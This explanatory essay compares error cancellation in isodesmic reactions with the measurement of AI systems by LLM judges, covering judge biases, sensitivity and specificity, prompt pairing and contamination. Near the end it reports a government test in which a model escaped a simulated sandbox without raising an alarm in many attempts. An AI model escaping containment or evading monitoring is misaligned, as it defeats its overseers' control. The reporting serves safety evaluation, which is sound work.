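If B3LYP's error is proportional to the number of 1,3 pairs, it is about 5 kJ/mol per pair in straight chains. For octane, the total is 29 kJ/mol, roughly half of the reaction energy. Earlier work by Paul Schleyer's group found a shortfall of about 4 to 8 kJ/mol per pair, depending on the functional. The error is larger for branched alkanes because branching creates more pairs. Neopentane, which has four carbons around a central one, has as many pairs as octane.

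Chemists can repair either the method or the equation. The dispersion correction repairs the method, and it reduces B3LYP's error from 27.6 to 1.5 kJ/mol. To repair the equation, they use propane, the smallest molecule that contains a 1,3 pair:

C<sub>m</sub>H<sub>2m+2</sub> + (m − 3) C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub> → (m − 2) C<sub>3</sub>H<sub>8</sub>

For a straight chain, this is the CBH-2 reaction, which keeps every 1,3 pair. The energy of the octane reaction falls from 55 to about 2.5 kJ/mol, which leaves little room for error from the functional. For branched alkanes, the fix is only partial. Neopentane has six 1,3 pairs, but its equation produces only three propanes, with one pair each, so half of the pairs disappear.

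### When a partial match makes the answer worse

PBE0 has a smaller error when the alkanes break up completely into atoms (7.1 kJ/mol) than when they split into ethane (20.4 kJ/mol), even though the ethane reaction is much better matched. (The figure for atoms also covers methane and ethane, which hardly matters here.) PBE0 makes the bonds of an alkane slightly too strong, and it leaves out much of the dispersion that helps hold the molecule together. In the reaction that produces atoms, these two errors nearly offset each other, so adding the missing dispersion raises the error from 7.1 to 44.2 kJ/mol. The ethane reaction, which is isodesmic, cancels most of the error in the bonds, leaving nothing to offset the missing dispersion.

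Chan and colleagues list a similar reversal for the 25 organic reactions on which Raghavachari's group tested its fragment corrections. With CBH-0, the M06-2X functional deviates from the high-level reference by an average of 10.5 kJ/mol. CBH-0 fragments have only one non-hydrogen atom each, so they cancel in any balanced reaction, and this figure is the functional's uncorrected error. The isodesmic correction, CBH-1, nearly doubles the deviation to 19.3 kJ/mol. CBH-2 reduces it to 9.2 kJ/mol, only slightly better than no correction.

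M06-2X is one of seven density functional methods, out of the 12 in the comparison, that get worse from CBH-0 to CBH-1. The deviation of another, ωB97XD, rises from 9.2 to 20.1 kJ/mol, then falls to 6.7 at CBH-2. The four methods based on the electrons' wave function, including Hartree–Fock, all improve from CBH-0 to CBH-1.

Offsetting errors are the most likely explanation here too. Suppose a functional makes an error of +30 kJ/mol because the reaction changes the types of bond, and another of −20 because it changes the bonds' surroundings. The total error is +10, but a correction that removes only the first error leaves −20, which is twice as large. The published deviations cannot confirm this, because they are averages of absolute values and don't show the errors' signs. But errors from the surroundings are certainly large in some of these reactions. For Diels–Alder reactions, in which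 two molecules join to form a ring and double bonds become single ones, CBH-1 reduces B3LYP's deviation only from 63.5 to 45.3 kJ/mol, and CBH-2 then reduces it to 3.7.

A partly matched comparison can therefore be less accurate than both an unmatched and a well-matched one. The methods with the smallest uncorrected errors are most at risk if their accuracy depends on errors that offset each other. Chemists can guard against this by going up another rung to see whether the answer changes. For all 12 functionals, CBH-2 gives a smaller deviation than no correction.

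### A reference unlike the target

Errors cancel only if they are equal on the two sides, whether they are large or small. *Molecular reference corrections for quantum Monte Carlo adsorption energies* (Fanta and Bajdich, 2026) illustrates this with an example from catalysis. In a fuel cell, oxygen turns into water on a platinum surface through the intermediates O, OH and OOH. To find how strongly each intermediate sticks to the metal, researchers need a reference, which is a set of gas molecules from which the intermediate could form. They usually choose water and hydrogen rather than oxygen gas, and this choice often makes density functional results more robust.

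Fanta and Bajdich used diffusion Monte Carlo, a method that samples the positions of the electrons at random. Besides random error, the method has a systematic one, because the user must fix in advance where the wave function changes sign. The size of this error varies with the kind of molecule. To see how it cancels, they first left out the metal and calculated the heat of forming OOH from each of the two references:

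½ H<sub>2</sub> + O<sub>2</sub> → OOH, error −0.026 eV

2 H<sub>2</sub>O → OOH + 3/2 H<sub>2</sub>, error +0.168 eV

One electronvolt (eV) is 96.5 kJ/mol, so the errors are −2.5 and +16.2 kJ/mol. Both errors come from the same calculated energy for OOH. The second equation is the first minus the formation of two water molecules. The method's error for forming each water molecule is −0.097 eV, so the second equation's error is −0.026 + 2 × 0.097 = 0.168 eV.

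Neither equation conserves bonds, but O<sub>2</sub>, like OOH, has a bond between two oxygen atoms, and water does not. Fanta and Bajdich attribute the small error of the first equation to cancellation between OOH and O<sub>2</sub>, which does not mean that the method describes either molecule well. The method may describe water and hydrogen more accurately than O<sub>2</sub>, and they could still be a worse reference for OOH. For the same reason, a reference AI system that the judge scores very accurately could be a poor match. The PBE functional shows a similar pattern, with errors of 0.004 eV for the first equation and −0.397 eV for the second. Coupled cluster theory, with errors of −0.014 and −0.015 eV, has so little error to cancel that the choice of equation hardly matters.

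Fanta and Bajdich correct the adsorption energy by dividing it into two steps. In the first, an isolated OOH binds to the platinum. They keep diffusion Monte Carlo for this step because they expect its errors to cancel well when the same OOH appears on both sides. In the second, OOH forms from water and hydrogen. They use coupled cluster theory here, which is practical because the molecules are small. The correction lowers the adsorption energy by 0.091 eV for O, 0.037 eV for OH and 0.183 eV (about 18 kJ/mol) for OOH. Errors of a few tenths of an electronvolt can change the predicted binding site.

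They then applied the repair to two intermediates on copper, HCO and COH. Both contain one atom each of hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, and the energies of both are measured relative to carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The correction raises the energy of HCO by 0.043 eV and lowers that of COH by 0.063 eV. No fixed correction per atom could make both changes, because the error depends on how the atoms are joined.

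The repair does not correct errors in the binding step, and it works only if the intermediate is still a recognisable molecule when it leaves the surface. Fanta and Bajdich also warn against transferring it to density functional theory, where the binding step can have large errors.

### Small errors in many copies

Large molecules need many small ones to balance them, and each copy brings its own error. Lara, Talbot and colleagues (2025) came across an extreme case while testing a way to speed up calculations in *An algorithm for atom-centered lossy compression of the atomic orbital basis*. Their algorithm discards the mathematical functions that contribute least to describing a molecule's electrons. They measure error as the resulting change in Hartree–Fock energy, not as deviation from experiment.

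In most of their tests, the errors partly cancelled. For different shapes of the same 20-carbon alkane, the error in the energy differences was about a tenth of that in the total energies. BSR36, a set of 36 bond separation reactions of hydrocarbons, behaved differently. For some of its reactions, the difference between the two sides was less accurate than any of the energies that went into it. Among their examples, the reaction that produces the most ethane is

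C<sub>14</sub>H<sub>20</sub> + 22 CH<sub>4</sub> → 18 C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>

The 18 ethanes together contribute an error of 2.75. The large molecule offsets only 0.55 of this, and methane offsets nothing, so the reaction energy is off by 2.20. This is four times the error of the large molecule and more than 14 times that of a single ethane. The table with these figures gives no unit, though the paper uses kcal/mol elsewhere.

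Methane has no error because its electrons fill only five orbitals, and the compressed set can reproduce all five exactly. Lara and colleagues blame the large number of ethanes, together with the lack of any error in methane to offset theirs. But the number of ethanes would not matter if every C–C bond had the same error as in ethane. C<sub>14</sub>H<sub>20</sub> has 18 C–C bonds, one for each ethane, so its error would also be 2.75 and the errors would cancel. Its actual error per C–C bond is only a fifth as large. This kind of error is therefore not a fixed amount per bond, and the coefficient of 18 multiplies the difference.

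The error also grows with the number of copies of a molecule. In four reactions from the set, the net error rises from 1.45 with 12 ethanes to 2.20 with 18. Lara and colleagues suggest using a stricter setting for molecules with large coefficients. For long alkanes, making the threshold for discarding functions a hundred times lower reduces the error by a factor of about ten, which would be about enough to compensate for a coefficient of ten.

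### A wrong reference value

A balanced equation cancels errors in the calculated energies, but not errors in the experimental heats of formation that the chemist takes from tables. Those errors enter the answer multiplied by the equation's coefficients.

C<sub>60</sub>, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, shows how much this can matter. Its measured heat of formation is 2,560 kJ/mol with an uncertainty of 100, so a good calculation could improve on the experiment. The ball's curvature strains its bonds, and flat molecules have no such strain. Chan and colleagues therefore describe reactions that use corannulene (C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>10</sub>), a bowl-shaped molecule with the same pattern of rings as a piece of the ball. The simplest one also uses benzene:

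C<sub>60</sub> + 10 C<sub>6</sub>H<sub>6</sub> → 6 C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>10</sub>

Corannulene's measured heat of formation was 458.5 kJ/mol, with a stated uncertainty of 9.2. Before relying on it, researchers calculated the value with a high-level method and an isodesmic-type reaction that they had checked on similar molecules. They got 485.2 kJ/mol. They first estimated the uncertainty at 7.9, and a later analysis reduced it to 4.4. The calculated value is 26.7 kJ/mol higher than the measured one, a difference almost three times the measurement's stated uncertainty.

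Chan and colleagues conclude that the measured value for corannulene is probably wrong by almost 30 kJ/mol. Two of them took part in the calculation, so they are not neutral, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Because the equation contains six corannulenes, using the measured value would have made the heat of formation of C<sub>60</sub> about 160 kJ/mol too low. That error is larger than the whole uncertainty of the old experiment, and a perfect match between the two sides of the equation would not have reduced it.

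### When valid reactions disagree

Adding or subtracting two isodesmic reactions gives another, so chemists can produce any number of them for one molecule. Karton and colleagues compared five for each of their branched alkanes. Even with a high-level method, the five answers for a single molecule differed by 1.3 to 13.4 kJ/mol, depending on the molecule.

For neopentane, they preferred the propane equation, which needs only two ethanes and three propanes but leaves some 1,3 pairs unbalanced. An equation that balances the pairs exactly needs eight ethanes on one side and six propanes and three methanes on the other, and each copy of a molecule adds to the uncertainty from the reference values.

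The choice of reference can matter even more when the quantity being estimated has no strict definition. Jabłoński describes how chemists estimate the attraction between two groups within a molecule by comparing the molecule's energy with its energy when twisted to separate the groups. For one molecule, the estimate ranges from −29 to −4 kJ/mol, depending on how far the twisted form is allowed to relax into its preferred shape. In another, the twist creates a new attraction between an aluminium atom and a double bond, which lowers the reference energy and makes the estimate highly unreliable.

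Chemists can also check a result without an experimental value for the target by seeing whether different reactions disagree. The researchers who studied C<sub>60</sub> used four reactions, each with a different flat molecule. In order of increasing size, these were benzene, naphthalene, phenanthrene and triphenylene. The larger molecules have more in common with corannulene, so the errors in the calculated energies should cancel better. But each reaction needs ten of the flat molecules, and the uncertainty in triphenylene's measured value alone adds 44 kJ/mol to the uncertainty of the result. The four answers ranged from 2,490.2 to 2,554.1 kJ/mol. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the answers from benzene and naphthalene, which gave 2,521.6 kJ/mol.

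A later study estimated an error bar for each of four reactions and took the range where all four overlapped. The result was 2,520.0 ± 20.7 kJ/mol, about 40 kJ/mol below the measured value but well within the measurement's uncertainty. Other groups have since calculated values between about 2,510 and 2,530 kJ/mol.

This check can also expose a wrong reference value if the reactions use that value a different number of times. The four reactions for C<sub>60</sub> produce 6, 8, 10 and 12 corannulenes. The old measured value would have lowered the first answer by 160 kJ/mol and the last by 320 kJ/mol, leaving them at least 96 kJ/mol apart, an obvious discrepancy.

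The check is weaker for the larger hollow carbon molecules. The later study used C<sub>60</sub> as the reference for C<sub>70</sub>, then C<sub>70</sub> for C<sub>76</sub>, and so on. For C<sub>70</sub>, it again took the overlap between two reactions, which gave 2,683.4 ± 17.7 kJ/mol. This range is narrower than the one for C<sub>60</sub>, although both reactions rely on the C<sub>60</sub> value. Because each reaction uses exactly one C<sub>60</sub>, if the C<sub>60</sub> value were 15 kJ/mol too high, both answers for C<sub>70</sub> would also be 15 kJ/mol too high and would agree just as closely.

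## Which errors subtract when two AI systems are compared

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations of software that looks up documents before it answers a question. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and also judged their faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. The researchers compared configurations by pairing their scores question by question, so that "any residual judge noise cancels across configurations being compared".

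Subtracting one reading from another increases random noise, as with the bathroom scale. Systematic error can cancel, and is more likely to in this design than in most. For example, judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, but here both answers come from GPT-5.1, so the preference gives neither an advantage. If one answer came from another company's model, the preference could bias the comparison.

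However, one model can write answers of very different lengths. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues had the same model answer 50 questions from the same documents under three instructions that differed only in the length they asked for. The shortest answers averaged 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 0.82 for faithfulness, while the longest averaged 249 tokens and scored 0.64. After a statistical adjustment for length, the longest answers scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.71. The adjustment is rough because the two sets differ so much in length, and some of the original gap may be real, since an answer with more claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. Using the same questions, documents, model and judge did not establish which answers were more faithful.

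The same problem affects the study's main comparison. A configuration called BALANCED scored 0.911 for faithfulness and a simpler one called STANDARD scored 0.739, but STANDARD had instructions to answer in one concise sentence and BALANCED to cite a passage for each claim. When the researchers tried both instructions on each configuration, with a larger collection of documents, asking for citations raised STANDARD's score by 0.161 and BALANCED's by 0.175. Under the same instruction, BALANCED led by only about 0.05 or 0.06. Levy and colleagues disclose this and warn against comparing scores across the two instructions. Most of BALANCED's 0.172 lead in the main comparison therefore comes from the difference in instructions.

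### Translating the chemistry

The table translates the parts of an isodesmic reaction into those of a matched comparison.

| Isodesmic reaction | Comparison of two AI systems |
|---|---|
| Computational method | Judge |
| Calculated energy of a molecule | Score of a system |
| Balanced atoms | Same prompts |
| Types of bond | Response features that the judge's errors attach to, such as length, format, hedging and manner of refusal |
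| Error per bond | Shift in the score per unit of a feature |
| Balanced bonds | Equal amounts of those features in both systems' responses |

Using the same prompts and judge for both systems does not balance the features of their responses, because each system writes its own. In chemical terms, the evaluator has used one method and balanced the atoms but not the bonds.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests how language models that judge safety respond to three features that often accompany safe responses: an opening apology, citations, and an offer to help with something else. The researchers add one of these to a response and leave the rest unchanged, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the addition. They also lengthen responses without changing the meaning and, for judges that compare two responses, swap the order. They conclude that language models' safety judgments are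 not robust to such features.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, gives an example of a judging error that depends on how a system refuses. Human raters checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had flagged 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless content, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could legitimately do instead. A system that refuses in one line would avoid these false alarms.

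The paper argues that because the judge overstates risk, the measured safety improvement is, if anything, too small. But when both models' scores are too high, the difference between them can be either too large or too small. The paper's conclusion holds if the judge raises false alarms at least as often on the protected model's safe responses as on the unprotected model's. If the protection makes refusals shorter, however, the judge could raise fewer false alarms on them, which could make the measured improvement too large.

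### What drops out of the difference

A simple model treats a system's score as a sum:

S<sub>A</sub> = T<sub>A</sub> + O + P + D<sub>A</sub> + N<sub>A</sub>

T<sub>A</sub> is the true level of the behaviour in system A. O is the judge's offset, meaning its general strictness or leniency, and P is the effect of the chosen prompts. D<sub>A</sub> is the system-dependent error and N<sub>A</sub> is random noise. The matched reference, B, has the same O and P, so subtracting its score gives:

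S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub> = (T<sub>A</sub> − T<sub>B</sub>) + (D<sub>A</sub> − D<sub>B</sub>) + (N<sub>A</sub> − N<sub>B</sub>)

The offset and the prompt effect cancel whatever their size, even if it is unknown. More prompts reduce the noise. Pairing the scores by prompt can also narrow the uncertainty, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it does not change the average difference. The system-dependent errors therefore remain unless they are equal for both systems.

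Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, includes a model that shows when they are equal. It adds to each score a nuisance term, which is the system's amount of some irrelevant feature multiplied by the strength of that feature's effect. With several features, the difference between the two systems' errors becomes:

D<sub>A</sub> − D<sub>B</sub> = Σ<sub>f</sub> g<sub>f</sub> (x<sub>f,A</sub> − x<sub>f,B</sub>) + Δr

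Here x<sub>f,A</sub> is the amount of feature f in A's responses, g<sub>f</sub> is the shift in the score per unit of that feature, and Δr is the residual. The sum has the same form as the bond term in the chemical model, with g<sub>f</sub> replacing the error per bond and the difference in features replacing the change in the number of bonds. If both systems' responses contain equal amounts of every feature, the sum is zero however strongly the judge reacts to those features.

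Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, fitted a more detailed model to about 350,000 judgments, in which nine judges scored AI systems' responses from 0 to 5. When two systems share the same judge and prompt, effects that depend only on the judge, only on the prompt, or only on how that judge reacts to that prompt cancel. A judge's tendency to rate one system higher than other judges do remains, and adding prompts does not reduce it because it is present on all of them.

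This limits a single judge's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects consistent differences between systems. Anand estimates that, with a pool of six current judges, one judge scoring unlimited prompts would reach a reliability of 0.80 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat prompts, and 0.93 on a set chosen to separate systems well. Adding an older judge and a deliberately weak one to the pool lowers the MT-Bench limit to 0.60. A single good judge can therefore be reliable enough, depending on the prompts.

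But this measures only how much judges disagree. If every judge favours long answers, their shared preference is counted as a real difference between systems. On three public prompt sets, Anand finds that length explains 13% to 17% of the variation between systems. Some of that variation may reflect quality, since a longer answer can be better. On the specially chosen prompts, which include explicit limits on format and length, length and score are almost uncorrelated. Setting such limits is one way to balance a known feature across systems.

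Subtracting system B's score from system A's gives a smaller error than A's score alone only if B's error has the same sign as A's and is less than twice as large. Suppose the judge scores A 5 points too high. If it scores B 4 points too high, the difference is off by only 1 point. If it scores B 12 points too high, the difference is off by 7, which is worse than A's score alone. If it scores B 3 points too low, the errors add up to 8. If it scores B perfectly, the difference is still off by 5, because B has no error to offset A's.

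### When the judge answers yes or no

Many safety judges mark each response simply as harmful or harmless. An error then flips a mark instead of adding a fixed amount to the score, so the additive model needs a change. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly clears. If a system's true harm rate is θ, the share of its responses that the judge marks as harmful is:

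p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this relation for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tests in which attackers try to get harmful responses out of a model.

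If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, the difference is:

p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> = J × (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)

Subtracting the scores removes the offset, but the true difference is still multiplied by J. If J is above zero, the safer system gets the lower score, though the gap looks smaller than it is.

In this example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so J is 0.7. System A gives harmful responses 10% of the time and system B 5%. The last column shows the results if the judge's specificity is 0.9 on A and stays at 0.8 on B.

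| | True harm rate | Judged harmful, same error rates | Judged harmful, higher specificity on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 27% | 18% |
| System B | 5% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| A minus B (percentage points) | 5 | 3.5 | −5.5 |

With equal error rates, the two scores are too high by 17 and 18.5 points, but the difference between them is off by only 1.5. In the last column, the judge is more accurate on A than before and no worse on B, yet the more harmful system now looks safer. Even a specificity of 0.84 on A would reverse the order.

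Specificity matters this much because most responses are harmless. At a true harm rate of 10%, lowering specificity by 0.05 raises the score by 4.5 points, while lowering sensitivity by 0.05 reduces it by only half a point. False alarms make up a larger share of the score as harm becomes rarer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests judges on planted clinical errors, estimates that if 1% of cases contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

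A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true harmful response rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge labels 46% of the first system's responses harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.9 and 0.7 on the second. J is 0.6 for both, so the entire gap comes from the offset, which cancels only if the specificities match.

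Medical researchers have long made the same distinction. They call misclassification non-differential if it is equally likely in the groups they compare, and differential if it is not. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that non-differential errors about who was exposed usually make an effect look smaller. In two case studies in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, errors about which patients had responded also led to underestimates of the treatment's effect.

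This error is cautious for a drug company that wants to show a treatment works, but not for an AI developer who wants to show that a new model is no more harmful than the old one. With the judge in the example, a real increase of 5 percentage points would be measured as 3.5, so a developer who tolerates increases of up to 4 points would wrongly accept the new model.

Dividing the scores has the opposite weakness, because a ratio does not remove the offset. If the judge never raised false alarms, the ratio would cancel its sensitivity and be correct. In the example, A is twice as harmful as B, but its score is only 1.15 times as high. This matters for AILuminate, which grades most systems by such a ratio. Suppose the true rates are 4% and 1.5%, as in the earlier example of a "Very Good" grade, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured rates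 are then about 4.96% and 2.49%, a ratio of just over 0.5, so the system drops to "Good". Subtracting the measured rates gives 2.48 percentage points, close to the true difference of 2.5.

### Harms that the judge misses

Using a single value of J means assuming that the judge detects every kind of harm equally well. If it flags one kind of harm no more often than it flags harmless responses, J is zero for that kind, and the comparison will not show any difference between the systems in that harm.

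Suppose the judge in the example catches crude harms as before but flags subtle ones only 20% of the time, the same rate as for harmless responses. Of System A's responses, 5% are crudely harmful and none are subtly harmful. Of System B's, 2% are crudely harmful and 10% are subtly harmful. The judge marks 23.5% of A's responses as harmful and 21.4% of B's, so B looks safer even though its total harm rate is more than twice as high. The judge applied the same standard to both systems, but its overall sensitivity differs between them because they produce different mixes of crude and subtle harm.

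If a functional neglects the 1,3-interactions in alkanes, this adds no error to the reaction energy when both sides of the equation have equally many of them. Similarly, if a judge misses a type of harm, this adds no error to the difference between two systems' scores when both do equal amounts of it. But readers won't learn from the comparison that either system does that harm.

Some AI judges miss violations far more often than they raise false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compares several judges' assessments with human labels. For Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations outnumber false alarms under every set of instructions. Fanar's ratio is about fourteen or twenty to one without worked examples in the prompt, and about five to one with them. These ratios also depend on how many violations the test contains, so they don't directly measure sensitivity. In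 addition, one judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from assessing responses that did violate human rights. If an evaluator discards such cases, the score leaves out some of the worst responses.

Using more judges helps only if they miss different errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, detection varies with both the judge and the type of error. MedGemma, which has medical training, does worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size, particularly on medication doses. The best single judge scores 0.81 on a measure of how well it distinguishes faulty cases from sound ones. Combining six judges raises the score only to about 0.85, which suggests that they miss many of the same errors.

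Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by experts. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised the ranking's reliability, or repeatability, from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and levelled off before the largest panels.

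### Bonds can be counted, response features cannot

The analogy is weakest in choosing what to match, because chemists can count bonds exactly but evaluators have no comparable list of the features of a response. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search automatically for unidentified judge biases, and finds biases in judges of different model families and sizes. An evaluator who has balanced length, format and manner of refusal therefore cannot know that no other feature affects the judge's verdict.

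Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes nuisance features by whether the evaluator can observe them. The evaluator can control for or randomize an observed feature, such as length. If the feature is hidden, its effect mixes with the behaviour under study, and a single benchmark cannot separate the two.

Even known features are hard to balance. Hedging, unlike length, has no obvious unit. A feature's effect can also change with its context. In tests by Levy and colleagues, asking for detail lowered the faithfulness score, while asking for a citation with each claim raised it, even though both instructions call for fuller answers than a single sentence. Chemists can account for a bond's surroundings by moving up the hierarchy of fragments, but evaluators have no such hierarchy for text.

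Balancing can also remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A system may be safer because it gives shorter and less detailed answers to dangerous questions, and comparing only responses of equal length would hide some of that advantage. Similarly, a homodesmotic reaction is designed to remove the energy difference caused by changing a carbon atom's hybridization. Before balancing a feature, an evaluator has to decide whether it is a source of error or part of the behaviour being measured.

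## What sharing the prompts and test conditions cancels

If two systems answer different prompts, one may score higher only because its prompts were easier. Giving both systems the same prompts removes that advantage and lets the evaluator compare their scores prompt by prompt. Miller (2024) argued for doing this with language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Other sciences had long analysed experiments this way, while AI developers often published scores without error bars.

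### Pairing the scores by prompt

Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Suppose that systems A and B each answer their own sample of n prompts, and that s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are their scores on single prompts. The variance of the gap between their average scores (the square of its standard error) is:

Var(unpaired) = [Var(s<sub>A</sub>) + Var(s<sub>B</sub>)] / n

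If both systems answer the same n prompts, it is:

Var(paired) = [Var(s<sub>A</sub>) + Var(s<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(s<sub>A</sub>, s<sub>B</sub>)] / n

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two systems tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. If their scores have equal variance, the paired variance is the unpaired variance multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores.

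Take a test with 1,000 prompts on which both systems have a true pass rate of 70%. A score that is either 0 or 1 then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.21 / 1,000), or 2.05 percentage points. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.45 points. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.0 points without pairing and 2.8 with it. To get the same precision without pairing, the evaluator would need 2,000 prompts for each system. (Miller's own worked example, also with a correlation of 0.5, puts the saving at a third of the variance, but the formula gives a half.)

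The two bathroom scale readings had independent random errors, so subtracting one from the other made the random error larger. Here the two systems' scores share part of their random error. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the scores is as precise as either score alone, and at higher correlations it is more precise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. In the example, correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 give the gap standard errors of 1.71 and 1.12 points, respectively.

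Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the prompts. A system can also answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next, and this luck is independent between systems. Miller considers yes-or-no scores on prompts whose difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Luck then accounts for two thirds of the variation in single scores, so even two systems with the same chance of success on every prompt would have scores with a correlation of only a third. If the evaluator averages four answers per prompt, the correlation rises to two thirds. Repeated answers help a paired comparison more than a single evaluation. For these two systems, averaging four answers cuts the variance of the paired gap to a quarter, but the variance of each system's own score only to half.

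The standard error needs to account for groups of related prompts. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it. A safety test that words one harmful request in twenty ways has the same structure. The twenty paired differences are likely to resemble one another, so an evaluator who counts them as independent will be far too confident in the gap between the systems.

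*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to get more information from each prompt in small tests such as AIME 2025. That test has only 30 mathematics problems, so one answer moves the score by more than three points. Dong and colleagues have the model choose between pairs of solutions written by other models. A model often chooses well even on problems it cannot solve, so its choices help to predict its accuracy. The method adjusts the score according to how far the observed choices depart from what the model would choose on average. Dong and colleagues prove that this adjustment lowers the variance whenever the choices carry information that the problem itself does not.

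Both techniques reduce random error but not bias. Pairing can make a biased comparison more misleading. Suppose the two systems in the example are equally good, but the test favors A by 3 points. The evaluator has about a 31% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for A without pairing and about a 54% chance with it, because pairing narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

### When the same set-up suits one system better

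A system's score depends on the instructions, tools and number of tokens the evaluator gives it. Choosing these to bring out what the system can do is called elicitation. For example, a limit on answer length does not affect a system that reasons briefly, but it may stop another before it reaches its conclusion.

Published scores for a single model suggest how much the set-up can matter. Dong and colleagues list four results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. A 2025 paper from the model's developer reports 65.2%, the independent evaluators Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis report 55.7% and 40.2%, and Dong and colleagues got 59.1% themselves. They attribute the spread to the randomness of the model's answers and the small size of such tests, but these are unlikely to explain all of it. With 198 questions, randomness in individual answers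 gives the gap between two runs a standard error of at most 5 points, and the widest gap here is 25. The evaluators probably differed in their prompts, length limits or rules for extracting the final answer.

Comparing one system's score from its developer with another's from an independent tester is not a matched comparison, even if the questions are identical. Running both systems in the same set-up helps, but the set-up may affect them differently, and the choice of shared settings can even reverse their ranking.

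Temperature is an example of a shared condition whose effect may not cancel. This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Evaluators sometimes set it to zero to remove random variation, which Miller advises against. In one of Miller's examples, a system answers true-or-false questions with a probability of being right that ranges evenly from one third to one. At normal temperature it gets 67% right on average. At zero it gets every question on which that probability is above a half, or 75%. A second system with a 60% chance of being right on every question would trail the first at normal temperature, but at zero it would get everything right and lead by 25 points. The second system is artificial, but in each comparison the two systems answer the same questions at the same temperature.

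An evaluator can instead give each system the set-up that suits it best, but the result then depends on how much work went into each set-up. Whether shared or tailored set-ups are fairer depends on what the comparison is for. A company choosing a model for an existing product wants to know how each one behaves in that product. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of each, and attackers adapt their methods to the system.

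Refusals complicate this further, because a system that refuses a task reveals little about its ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, faced this problem when comparing how well models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the research, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. AISI used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

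Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. Over all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded in 14% of its attempts would look nearly equal by that measure, even though Mythos 5.2 succeeded about three times as often when it tried. Excluding refusals is sensible for measuring ability, but it would be a poor way to measure how often a model does harm, because refusing is part of that behaviour.

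### Test items that one system has already seen

Published test questions often end up in the text that developers train models on, a problem evaluators call contamination. A matched comparison does not cancel the effect of contamination, because two systems given the same question can still differ in whether their training data included it.

Suppose that two systems would each get 70% on questions new to them, but a fifth of the test was in system A's training data and A answers 95% of that part correctly. A's score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%, so it appears to lead by 5 points. Adding questions from the same published source would not remove this error, because A's training data probably included a similar share of those. If both systems had trained on the same fifth and gained equally from it, each score would be 5 points too high and the gap would be correct.

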